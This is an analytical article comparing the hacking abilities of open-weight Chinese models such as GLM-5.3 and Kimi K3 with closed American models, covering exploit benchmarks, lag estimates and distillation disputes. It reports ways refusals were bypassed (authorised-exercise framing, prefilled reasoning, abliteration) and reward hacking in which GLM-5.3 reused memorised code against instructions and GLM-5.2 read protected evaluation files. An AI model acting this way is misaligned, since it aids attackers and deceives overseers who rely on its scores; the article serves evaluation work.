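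Anthropic might have an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that the company is considering a stock-market listing and speculates that closed developers are losing customers to cheaper open-weight models. Still, Anthropic does not seem to have run Mythos Preview badly to make GLM-5.3 look equal to it. In Lee and Brumley's own runs, with three tries at each flaw, Mythos Preview must have succeeded in at least 18 of 123 attempts, or 15%, close to the 14% that Anthropic reports.

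Anthropic's second benchmark is private. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* explains that it uses 100 random tasks from projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. The model has to achieve a full control-flow hijack, which means choosing what instruction the program carries out next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved none, and Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also solved none.

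These counts are so small that the difference between four successes and six could easily be luck (p is about 0.75). If Kimi K3 attempted the same number of tasks, even the difference between four and none has a p-value of about 0.12, so this benchmark alone is not enough to show that GLM-5.3 is better than Kimi K3. The result is consistent with ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 often reached code execution and Kimi K3 never did.

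### New flaws in a browser

Anthropic's most worrying result came from a researcher's work with GLM-5.3 on the Linux version of a popular browser. The model found several unknown vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit. If a user visited a malicious web page, the exploit could read any file on the user's computer. According to Kumari, the researcher spent less than an hour on the work, which the model carried out over the course of a day. In other sessions, researchers found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software.

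This is the best evidence that GLM-5.3 can find serious flaws as well as exploit them. It also goes further than ExploitBench, which tests the JavaScript engine outside the browser.

But it shows what the model can do at its best and gives no success rate. The person guiding the model worked for Anthropic's security research team and presumably knew where to look, what to ask and when to drop a bad lead. A beginner would probably get less from it in the same time. Nobody has published a test of GLM-5.3 with users who lack security training, like the Anthropic engineers who got exploits overnight from Mythos Preview.

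The flaws also remain mostly secret, for good reason. The researchers reported the flaws in the browser to its maintainer and were still reviewing the others when Kumari wrote. Until patches come out, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's assessment of how serious the flaws are, as they did with Mythos Preview in April.

Anthropic also had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash build an exploit from two known flaws, one in Chrome, but that experiment concerns how quickly attackers can use flaws that already have a patch.

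### How a setting hid most of GLM-5.3's ability

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, published the most recent of these tests on 30 October. Earlier that month, after testing GLM-5.2, it had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It repeated the test with GLM-5.3 to see whether that was still true.

GLM-5.3 at first seemed worse at writing exploits than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), it averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The AI safety institute at Japan's IPA checked the logs and found that the model had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so even a perfect exploit for one of those would have scored nothing.

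The fault lay in the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. The institute changed three settings:

- it sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message;
- it kept the reasoning it received in the model's context;
- it explicitly switched on the model's reasoning mode.

GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, or 52.1%, and every task now received a grade. GLM-5.2's average rose only to 3.37. The institute made all three changes at once, so it can't say which mattered most.

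The institute's corrected result is very close to Z.ai's own. The institute got 8.34 points out of 16 with one try at each flaw, and Z.ai's score of 54.4% is about 8.70 points. CAISI, a US government body, got about 9.8 by counting the best of three tries. The three testers have different interests but roughly agree on what GLM-5.3 can do on this benchmark.

GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on 8 of the 41 flaws. It ran its own code on 7 of these and gained control over the program's next instruction on the eighth. GLM-5.2 never reached the top tier, and Opus 4.8 reached it once. At Anthropic's success rate of 12%, 41 single attempts would produce about 5 cases of code execution, so 7 is well within the expected range.

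| Who tested, and when | Model | Result on ExploitBench | Comparison in the same test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI and AISI, July | Kimi K3 | 32% score; code execution on 0 of 41 flaws | Best models: code execution on 20 of 41 on average |
| Z.ai, August | GLM-5.3 | 54.4% score | Mythos 5: 78.0% score |
| Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3 | Complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
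| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | GLM-5.3 | 52.1% score; code execution on 7 of 41 flaws | Opus 4.8: 32.6% score |

A tester who had stopped at the first run's 0.61 would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was harmless. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model can keep changing the settings until it works, and the institute warns that a model may have an ability that one set-up fails to reveal. Low scores for open-weight models, including Kimi K3, are therefore best read as minimums.

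Price may matter as much as the score. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost the institute an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw. Lee and Brumley paid about $204 for an average attempt with Mythos Preview. The two tests used different set-ups, but at these prices an attacker could afford about twelve attempts with GLM-5.3 for the price of one with Mythos Preview. Both models fail about seven times out of eight, so being able to retry cheaply is an advantage, except on flaws the model cannot handle.

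The institute also cautions that an exploit that takes over V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in the test would still have to get past the browser's other defences. It adds that the grading confirms only that an exploit did what the task required, so someone would have to read the submitted code to find out which weakness it used.

### Irregular's attack scenarios

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October on 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios, which draw on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. It used one compromised application to reach a network's internal services, built other routes through the network and coordinated its work on several machines. It repaired its own scripts when they broke. It did not refuse any of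 the tasks.

Counting scenarios completed "at least once" doesn't measure how reliable the model is. A scenario that GLM-5.3 completes in every attempt counts the same as one it completes only once, and more attempts can raise the count but never lower it. An occasional success might be enough for an attacker with time, but in a real network the failed attempts could alert defenders.

The best closed models are far ahead here. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The scenarios were not identical, so the exact ratio means little, but they would have to be very different to explain the gap between three of 13 and nine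 of ten.

### Code from memory

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Its researchers then reviewed the transcripts, with the help of an AI agent, to see how the model arrived at its answers. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result.

Developers train language models on large amounts of open-source code, so a model may have memorized a file as it was before the researchers changed it. The model can then find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the original is already in the model's parameters.

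Pogorelec notes that the remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding it had already made. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that the model would have failed in all those runs without the code. Using remembered code did not break the test's rules.

Memory distorts scores most on tests that use planted flaws, because the model may remember the original code without them. A real zero-day has been in the code all along, so there is no clean version to remember. A high score on planted flaws could therefore greatly overstate how many new flaws the model would find.

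The vulnerabilities in CyberGym are real but old (disclosed from 2017 onwards, according to noze), and their patches are public. A model that has memorized the patched code can locate the mistake, although it still has to write an input that triggers it. This may partly explain why the best models now score above 80%.

ExploitBench gives the model the patch, so remembering it adds little, but remembering an exploit or technical write-up would help more. The grading requires a working exploit, but Japan's AI Safety Institute says it cannot tell from its results whether GLM-5.3 worked out its exploits during the test or drew on ones it had learned. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because anyone who has not installed the patch is just as exposed if the model remembers how to exploit the flaw.

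The new browser flaws are the strongest evidence that GLM-5.3 does more than reproduce what it learned in training, because nobody had published anything about them. Kimi K3's failure on FrontierCyber, which also uses real targets, is informative for the same reason. Such results are far scarcer than benchmark scores because experts need a long time to confirm each one.

Irregular then explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from outputting code from memory. The model still repeatedly reproduced remembered code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good grade by getting around a rule that the grade was supposed to depend on. The researchers could spot the violations because the remembered code appeared in the output. They would probably not have noticed if a model had used its memory without writing the code out.

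Irregular says closed models also rely on remembered code. This mainly makes every model look better at finding flaws than it is, and it would favor GLM-5.3 over its American rivals only if Z.ai had trained on more of the test material than they had. GLM-5.3 also broke instructions, which is a separate concern for defenders, who might give it access to their own systems and expect it to stay within limits.

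### Getting past the refusals

An attacker can use these abilities only if the model complies. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused direct malicious requests but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the same kind of request as an authorised security exercise. It complied 92% of the time when they also wrote the beginning of its reasoning. A version with altered weights complied in every case. Fasano and colleagues say the techniques did not work against Claude models with safeguards.

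The altered version came from abliteration, which edits a model's weights to make it less likely to refuse. The refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3% and 2% on two sets of harmful requests, and to 12% on a third. The model lost little of its ability, and ITmedia reports that some cyber scores fell by only a few percent. The work took about 2,200 hours on a graphics processor. Anthropic puts the cost at $4,400, although Tom's Hardware attributes that figure to GLM-5.3-Flash.

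Tom's Hardware doubts that ordinary criminals could afford all this. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens on eight suitable rented processors would cost about $8,400 and take more than eleven days. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the machine produces only 100 tokens a second, and such hardware can normally handle many requests at once. Attackers also don't need to pay for the abliteration, because they can download modified versions of GLM-5.3 that several developers published within days of its launch.

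A model can comply with a request and still fail to carry out the attack. The 64% and 92% figures measure how often the model tried, while the exploit tests measure how often such attempts succeed.

### April's model is no longer the leader

In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3, which appeared in August, tied with Mythos Preview, a model from April. That gap fits CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 trails the American frontier by about four months. Anthropic already had Mythos 5 by August, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

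No published test has run all four models on the same tasks. The comparison with Mythos 5 relies on Z.ai's own figures, and the only comparison with GPT-6 Astra comes from Irregular's scenarios. Both comparisons have weaknesses, but they show gaps in the same direction, and those gaps are much larger than the six exploits that separated GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview is still the right comparison for some purposes, because software that was vulnerable to it in the spring is no safer now unless someone has patched it. GLM-5.3's tie with Mythos Preview is the relevant result for defenders who want to know whether attackers can do what Anthropic feared in April. The comparison with Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra matters more to defenders who have access to those models, because it suggests they can still find and test exploits that someone using GLM-5.3 would miss.

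## How far behind the leading American models are they?

In most 2026 tests, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best American models at hacking. Researchers measure this lag by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a new open-weight model on the same tests, then calculating the time between their release dates.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, for example, were about equally good at writing exploits in Anthropic's test. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August:

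23 days left in April + 31 in May + 30 in June + 31 in July + 25 in August = 140 days

If GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, the lag is 20 weeks, or 4.6 months. Most disagreements about the lag are about which models count as equal. If GLM-5.3 is a little worse than Mythos Preview, its equal is an older, weaker model, and the lag is longer. The figure also applies only to the day of release. Closed models keep improving after that, so the best open-weight model falls further behind until the next one comes out.

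### AISI's July study

The UK's AI Security Institute made its first public estimate of this gap in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that each seemed likely to be the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

Both models first attempted 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI considers 18 of them suitable for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

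GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Epoch AI lists 5 February as the release date of both, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, so the lag was 131 days, just over four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparison included only eight expert tasks, too few to judge the hardest work with much confidence. But when AISI repeated it with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

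AISI also tested the models on its cyber ranges, running each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, a lag of 204 days. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep track of a long plan. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

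DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on that test, a result not reflected in AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

AISI estimated that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, and it says the lag has since narrowed. It never published those earlier tests, so outsiders cannot check the change, and the newer estimate rests on only two models. Kimi K3, released in July, offers some support for a shorter lag. In the test CAISI ran with AISI, it got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.6 had, so its lag on that range was a little over five months.

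AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February and earlier, when progress was fast but fairly steady. The models that followed did much better on the same range. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI's chart, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 almost finish the attack, while GLM-5.2 gets about a third of the way through.

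### How CAISI turns many tests into one score

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, combines the results of many tests into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students and questions at the same time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

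p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. It then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. For example, if one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 91% of the time. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

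On this scale GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, which gives the same four-month lag as AISI's short tasks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and again estimated a lag of about four months. Z.ai had made its model much better at exploits in the ten weeks between the two releases, but the leading American models had also improved.

The formula assumes one number can describe a model's hacking ability, and CAISI's results suggest this is only roughly true. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On CTF-Archive, a set of exercises in which the model breaks into a program to obtain hidden text, GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66%. The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 also varies by test. If all the tasks within each test were equally hard, GLM-5.2 would be about 280 points behind on ExploitBench and about 190 behind on CTF-Archive. The combined score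 would fall between the two and describe neither skill very well.

The score is also less certain for a model that has taken fewer tests. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than other models because its score came from ExploitBench alone.

### Why the choice of test matters so much

Epoch AI finds a longer lag on its own index of hacking ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, scores where the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before late August is about February, when Opus 4.6 came out. AISI's short tasks and CAISI's score had already put GLM-5.2, the previous model, at Opus 4.6's level.

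The two organisations also disagree about whether the Chinese models are relatively strong at hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind at hacking but six months behind overall, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind at hacking but have averaged four months behind in general ability since January 2026.

The mix of tests probably explains much of this. ExploitBench is one of only two current hacking tests in CAISI's score, and Z.ai says GLM-5.3's largest improvement over GLM-5.2 was in exploitation. An index with more kinds of tests would give that improvement less weight.

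| Who measured | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking assessment | About 4 months |
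| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

Some tests give a much shorter lag than any of these. In June, Axios reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. On those tests it had almost no lag. Z.ai's CyberGym figures would put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a close relative of Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, so the lag would be at most 77 days. But CyberGym no longer separates the best models, so a much less capable newcomer can look equal to the latest leader, which makes the lag look short.

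A developer's choice of test can have the same effect. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had come out exactly two months before GLM-5.2's weights, so by that ranking the lag would be two months at most. CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 a programming test that it had written and kept private so that no developer could have trained on it. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

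The lag is longest for long attacks. According to Pogorelec, GLM-5.3's results on Irregular's attack scenarios followed a progression that Irregular had already seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2. That model was released on 11 December 2025, which makes the lag 257 days, or more than eight months. But Irregular did not match the two models score for score, so this figure is best read as an upper limit.

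Even on a single index, it can be hard to tell which model matches another. Epoch AI's general index scores Opus 4.6 at 155.3, with a confidence interval from 152.4 to 163.1. The best estimates for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) both lie inside that interval, although the models came out five months apart. The errors may partly cancel when models are run on the same tests, so the order of the models could be more certain than the intervals suggest. But a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag means very little.

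### Public dates and internal dates

A developer usually has a working model some time before the public hears of it, so public dates can understate how far ahead the closed developers are. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, attributes this point to Epoch AI's analysis of general ability.

Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 before announcing it, so the lag changes only by the difference between the two companies' waiting periods. For example, if Anthropic had held Mythos Preview for two months before announcing it and Z.ai had held GLM-5.3 for one, the lag between the finished models would be about 170 days instead of 140. Outsiders do not know the actual waiting periods.

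Internal dates are better for judging which developer is technically ahead, but defenders' lead time runs from the day they could first use the closed model to the day attackers could run an equal one without safeguards. The 140-day figure is therefore about right for Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. Most other defenders got a model of that class only when Fable 5 opened to everyone on 9 June, 77 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Fable 5 also had safeguards that restricted its use for hacking.

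The lag also depends on which end date is used. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its paid service before releasing the weights, and counting to the announcement on 14 August shortens the lag from 140 days to 129. But an attacker using the paid service had to get past Z.ai's screening, so the release of the weights better marks when safeguards stopped being enforceable.

### What four to seven months is worth

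A lag in months does not say how much better the leading model is. For that, researchers use a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a chosen rate of success, measured by how long the same tasks take a human expert. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the leading models' time horizon for hacking, at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (Help Net Security quotes the estimate). If progress continued at that rate, the leader's advantage after a given lag would be:

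advantage = 2^(lag in months / 4.7)

A lag of four months is 0.85 doublings, so the leading model could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model could. A lag of seven months is about 1.5 doublings, or tasks 2.8 times as long. If the best closed model could reliably do work that takes an expert ten hours, the best open-weight model would reliably do tasks that take an expert between 3.5 and 5.5 hours.

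Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured the same thing with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, or one doubling, which is within the range from AISI's figures.

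Measuring the lag in doublings also makes it less clear that the open-weight models are catching up. AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, put the doubling time at eight months. At that rate, the 2025 lag of six to ten months equals 0.75 to 1.25 doublings. At the newer, faster rate, the 2026 lag equals 0.85 to 1.5 doublings. On these estimates, the lag would have shortened in months while the gap in ability stayed the same or grew slightly.

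Whether the open-weight models have gained ground depends on whether progress really sped up. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months covers the whole period since late 2024, so the older estimate may have been too slow. If the faster rate already applied throughout 2025, that year's lag equalled 1.3 to 2.1 doublings, and the open-weight models have gained ground. That seems somewhat more likely than a recent speed-up because AISI had more data when it made the later estimate, but the evidence is not conclusive.

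Both calculations may understate the lead that closed models took in April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did significantly better than the 4.7-month trend and completed almost all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could no longer properly measure how long a task would have to be for them to fail.

### Effort and price

Testers also affect a model's score through elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of it, for example with better tools, corrected settings or more tokens. In Lyptus's study, GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The extra tokens alone added almost 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate.

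This is more than the whole lag in most estimates, so a comparison is only fair if the testers treat both models alike. AISI gave every model the same token limit, but it made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' results and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommended and reproduced some of the company's published results on other subjects to check that its copy of GLM-5.2 worked properly. Such checks matter because the faulty settings that Japan's AI Safety Institute first used would have made GLM-5.3 appear further behind than GLM-5.2.

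Equal numbers of tokens do not mean equal costs. AISI calculated what its tests would have cost at the developers' advertised prices:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 100-million-token range run | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| A 100-million-token range run | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
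| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they are little help in estimating the cost of harder work. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose prices may differ.

For an attacker limited by money, low prices could make up for much of the lag. The cost of one range run with Opus 4.6 buys about 1.85 times as many tokens from GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 used the extra tokens as well as GPT-5.3-Codex did in Lyptus's study, the gain would equal almost four months of progress, close to its whole lag on the short tasks. No published test has shown that GLM-5.2 uses them that well, and its stall at step 11 suggests that more tokens might not help on a long attack. Low prices are more useful for attacks the model can already carry out, because an attacker can try them on more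 targets.

### How the forecasts turned out

Several people predicted in June 2026 how soon a rival to Mythos Preview would arrive, but some of the predictions were too vague to check. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The leaders did not say how anyone could tell whether this had happened.

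Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, put the gap between the best Chinese and Western models at 20 to 30 percent. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes that nobody could verify his claims. Readers also cannot convert a percentage into months without knowing which test it refers to, and the gap varies by test. GLM-5.3 scores about the same as Mythos 5 on CyberGym but 30 percent lower on ExploitBench.

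Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, gave a more specific estimate on 4 June. He said open models might be five to seven months behind the leaders, and AISI expected them to catch up with Mythos within months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). A lag of five to seven months from Mythos Preview's announcement would end between 7 September and 7 November. GLM-5.3's weights came out on 25 August, 13 days before that period, so his estimate was slightly too long if exploit-writing is the measure.

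Epoch AI had estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation. If closed models had stayed on trend and reached that level seven months later, and open-weight models had followed four to seven months after that, the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview would have appeared between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 matched it, at least for exploits, six months or more earlier than this implied. AISI was therefore sensible to refuse to make predictions from the lag it had measured.

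The best-known forecast came from Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Z.ai. Soon after the release of GLM-5.2, he estimated that a Chinese "Mythos-class" model would arrive by the end of 2026. The Decoder, which reported the estimate, did not define the term. If it means a model that writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, Z.ai produced one four months before that date.

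Tang presumably knew more than outsiders about what Z.ai was training, so he may have made his forecast deliberately cautious. But Z.ai later said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected, which suggests that he may not have known how close it was. He could still be wrong on a stricter definition, because Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the leading closed models from February, before Mythos Preview.

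## How did Chinese developers get this far, and can the lag be kept?

Z.ai took about two months to get from GLM-5.2, which never produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench, to GLM-5.3, which succeeds about one time in eight. The company credits post-training, the training done after the base model is built. American officials and developers say Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Some of the apparent progress also comes from the tools people build around a model.

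More than one of these explanations can be true. Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, normally happens during post-training, so Z.ai's account does not by itself rule it out.

### Training on tasks that a computer can mark

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on an earlier model in the series, describes how the company trains its models. In base training, the model learned to predict text from 27 trillion tokens, and Z.ai prioritized code and reasoning early on. Z.ai then gradually raised the amount of text the model could handle at once from 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Post-training included three rounds of reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on work as an agent, then on general tasks.

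GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai states in its model card that "every gain comes from post-training". Outsiders can partly check this because both sets of weights are public, and post-training usually changes a model's weights only slightly. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't check it.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In a common form, each attempt changes the weights like this:

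change in weights ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here r is the reward (say 1 for success and 0 for failure), b is the model's average reward on that task, and the last term is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. If the model always fails or always succeeds, r equals b and the model learns nothing. It learns most from tasks it solves about half the time, so the developer needs a large supply of tasks at the right difficulty and a cheap way to score millions of attempts.

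Software flaws suit this well because a program can confirm a crash or a working exploit automatically, as the graders in CyberGym and ExploitBench do. Judging a legal opinion, by contrast, takes a human reader. Partial success is also easy to score, which helps when complete exploits are still too hard for the model.

Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and counted its verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also trained on attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch, which keeps one slow attempt at a long task from leaving expensive chips idle.

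A model may also learn to fool the checker. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 did this more than GLM-5.1, reading protected evaluation files and downloading reference solutions during training, so the company built a guard against it. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes the disclosure.

Z.ai deliberately had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, Axios reported, so the hacking ability that the company calls "emergent" did not come from ordinary programming practice alone. The model improved more than expected at exploiting vulnerabilities, but some improvement was probably expected, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that the model was pursuing available rewards for exploitation.

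The scores fit this account. Z.ai reports that on ExploitGym, a timed test of attack development with 869 tasks, GLM-5.2 completed 39 in six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130. The odds of success rose by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.6 on CyberGym, where scores were already high.

It also fits that GLM-5.3 didn't beat GLM-5.2 in Semgrep's August test, which looks for a kind of flaw that doesn't cause a crash. These flaws, called insecure direct object references (IDORs), occur when a program returns a record without checking that it belongs to the person asking. A user might change the number in a web address and see somebody else's invoice. Semgrep warns that results vary from run to run, so GLM-5.3's slightly lower score isn't evidence of a decline. But an improvement as big as the one on ExploitGym would probably have been visible.

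### Did they copy American models?

Distillation is normal when a developer uses its own models, and Z.ai uses a form of it between stages of its training. The dispute is about companies that collect a rival's outputs in secret and against its terms. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to The Next Web, Anthropic alleged 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million of those exchanges, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Anthropic did not name Z.ai.

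Sixteen million exchanges contain very little text by the standards of base training. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about a thousandth of what Z.ai used to train GLM-5's base model. Distillation on this scale can't replace base training, but it can be used in post-training to teach a model that already knows a great deal how to work through problems.

The White House repeated the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities based mainly in China. It argued that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable only on selected benchmarks.

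Lebovic (2026) replied the next day with a counter-example in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He tested models on ten scenarios based on vulnerabilities that his team had found and never published, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Each model had to find and exploit the flaws within 5 million or 25 million tokens per scenario. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which critics allege was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6, as did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is also alleged to be distilled.

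The flaws were secret, so the Chinese developers could not have trained on the answers. If their models were distilled, the result disproves the claim that distilled models are always worse outside public benchmarks. But the result can't show whether they were distilled. Z.ai may have distilled Opus 4.6 and then improved on it with reinforcement learning, or it may not have needed Opus 4.6.

Lebovic concedes a good deal to the White House memorandum. The previous large Qwen model had scored well on public benchmarks but did badly on his test, as the White House would predict. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1, and he does not claim that ten scenarios represent a model's full abilities. CAISI's later result for GLM-5.2 also partly supports the White House, because that model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but fell well short of it on a private programming test. The "selected benchmarks" criticism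 seems fair for some Chinese models on some skills, but not as a general rule.

#### The case of Kimi K3

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports his claim that the company had an internal platform for switching between access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot had not responded, and Beijing had earlier called such accusations groundless. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

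There is some public evidence that Claude's outputs reached Kimi K3's training data. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sampled the model's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them (The Insider). But Claude's answers are widely available online, so a developer can collect them unintentionally. The name also doesn't show which version of Claude the model learned from.

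Fable 5 was public too briefly before Kimi K3's release to explain most of what Kimi K3 knows, though earlier Claude models could explain more. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and an American government order took it offline three days later. It was still unavailable on 1 July, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had at most about 18 days of public access to Fable 5 before then. That may be enough to collect examples for a last round of post-training, but it leaves little time to use them.

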